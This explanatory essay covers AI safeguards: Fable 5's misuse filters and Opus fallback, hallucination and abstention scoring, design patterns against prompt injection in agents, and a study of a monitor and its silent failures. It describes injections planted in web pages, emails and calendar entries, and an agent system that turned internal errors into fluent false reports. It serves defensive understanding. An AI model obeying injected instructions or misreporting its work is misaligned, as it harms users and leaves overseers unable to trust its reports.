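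The new filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of advanced AI. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a filter flags a request, the system reruns it on an Opus model, notifies the user and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If Opus's own safeguards also block the request, the user can edit it and try again. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead.

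The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A user who switches back to Fable may trigger the filters again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

Developers who use the model through its programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a reason for stopping and status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only the status code may therefore mistake a block for a normal answer.

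Fallbacks are usually safer than the main function because they are simpler or better tested, but Opus is safer here because it is less capable. In the areas where the filters trigger, Fable's test scores are close to those of Opus 4.8, so users whose requests are correctly flagged gain little over using the older model.

The filter for requests about advanced AI development originally worked differently. According to the launch text that Interconnects quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the system would make Fable less effective without telling the user, for example by modifying the prompt, instead of switching models. This turned what could have been a signalled omission into a content failure, since the user would receive a worse answer and have no reason to distrust it. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced this hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus.

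The visible filters also triggered on harmless requests. The question "What is protein?" triggered a switch, Understanding AI reports in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests, but says they trigger in under 5% of sessions. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company still advises against using the model for professional biology research.

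The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* defends the arrangement on the grounds that Anthropic would never have given the public an unfiltered model, so without the filters users would have had Opus all the time instead of about 5% of the time. This is a good argument for having a fallback, but it doesn't justify hiding it.

These safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to test a model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus. For example, if Fable answers 90% of a test correctly and Opus 70%, and the filters send a fifth of the questions to Opus, the measured score is 86%, which doesn't accurately describe either model.

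Anthropic also checks conversations after the model has answered. In *self-assessment*, the model follows a short added instruction to rate the safety of the conversation it has just had. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. A model that failed to recognise a harmful request when answering it may also miss it afterwards. Still, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other checks had missed.

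In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the danger of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. He writes that the company has paused general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A filter good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one, because each harmful request it misses can do more damage.

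### When the answer is unknown

Misuse filters don't catch wrong answers to innocent questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many such answers to how developers train and test models. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

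Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while an abstention scores zero, so developers who train for high scores train models to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting

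*t* / (1 − *t*)

points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, but one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. Answering pays only when confidence exceeds the target, which is Chow's rule in the form of an exam.

OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models, both now old, on a test of short factual questions.

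| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores higher than the newer model on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, although it is wrong nearly three times as often. The newer model is still far from reliable, since more than half of the answers it does give are wrong.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, such as those with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where this training is most useful. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

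In November 2025, Jackson, Keating and colleagues published *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. This corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, which is lenient for a safety function. Only three of the models tested scored above zero, so the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Newer models may do better, but developers who want abstention evidently have to measure and reward it separately from accuracy.

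### Patterns for agents

An agent can do harm even if its user is honest. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. A filter may miss such instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six patterns that restrict what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text. The patterns work even if nothing detects the injection, but each makes the agent less useful.

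| Pattern | Restriction | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It cannot do anything the developers did not list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its plan before reading outside data | It cannot change the plan in response to the data |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | It cannot pass on details that do not fit the permitted answers |
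| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | The model in charge cannot react to what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance that controls the tools and the data | It struggles with tasks that nobody can lay out in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | It may lose details of the request |

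Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's appointments to a colleague. Under "plan then execute", the agent commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to that colleague. An injection hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient or delete files. It can still change the text of the email, so the pattern only limits the damage.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much usefulness an agent loses under an advanced "code then execute" design. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, their system completed 77% with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That is a modest loss, but the guarantee covers only the security rules that somebody has written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend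 agents designed for particular tasks, where developers know which actions are necessary.

Broader catalogues give less detail about protection. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 patterns, mostly for planning, reflection and cooperation between agents. Its "multimodal guardrails" pattern combines an input check with an output monitor, and its listed drawbacks include extra computing. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes guardrails at several points, including the agent's goals, plans and tools, so that one layer can catch what another misses. As with other combined checks, engineers cannot multiply the layers' miss rates to get the overall miss rate, especially if every layer relies on a similar language model.

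### Ten errors by one monitor

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that checked the output of an agent system that had sometimes turned internal errors into fluent, false reports. Once, the system had captured error pages and written an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis". Wu also kept a log of the monitor's own failures, a kind of record few developers publish.

Five fixed rules check the text for signs of such reports. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text. The model must quote its evidence word for word, and the software discards any quotation that does not appear in the text.

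In tests, the rules caught all six known false reports and raised no alarms on four sound ones, but missed all four false reports of a new kind. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left no trace in the text that users received, so no monitor that reads only this text could have detected them. Because the monitor raised no alarms in 12 days of live operation, Wu reports its live precision as undefined.

The monitor also failed silently ten times during its development and trial. Five of the failures were:

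| What went wrong | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| The monitor scanned three disabled jobs instead of the live ones, while its log reported success | 5 days |
| It read the first 2,000 characters of a sound document and reported that the document was cut off | 1 report |
| Its own tests wrote invented failures into the live records | About 2 months |
| Its verdicts were supposed to start affecting quality scores, but arrived after the scoring step had begun | 1 day |
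| If it failed to write its daily report, it would record the status "ok" | Until an audit found the fault |

The monitor caught none of the ten in ordinary operation. People found them by auditing the code, tracing data and reading the monitor's reports sceptically. Only the false claim about the cut-off document came from a language model misreading a text. The others were mostly ordinary software faults, which a better model would not have prevented.

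Wu both built and judged the monitor, with help from Claude, and the log covers only one system, so it cannot show how often monitors fail elsewhere. But protections at large companies are sometimes not running either. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and its headline puts the gap at 11 months.

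Wu's remedy is to disable each rule in turn and confirm that the old failure it guards against now gets through. If the result stays the same, the rule was doing nothing. This test is needed because 67 checks in the same agent system had once run for months without checking anything.
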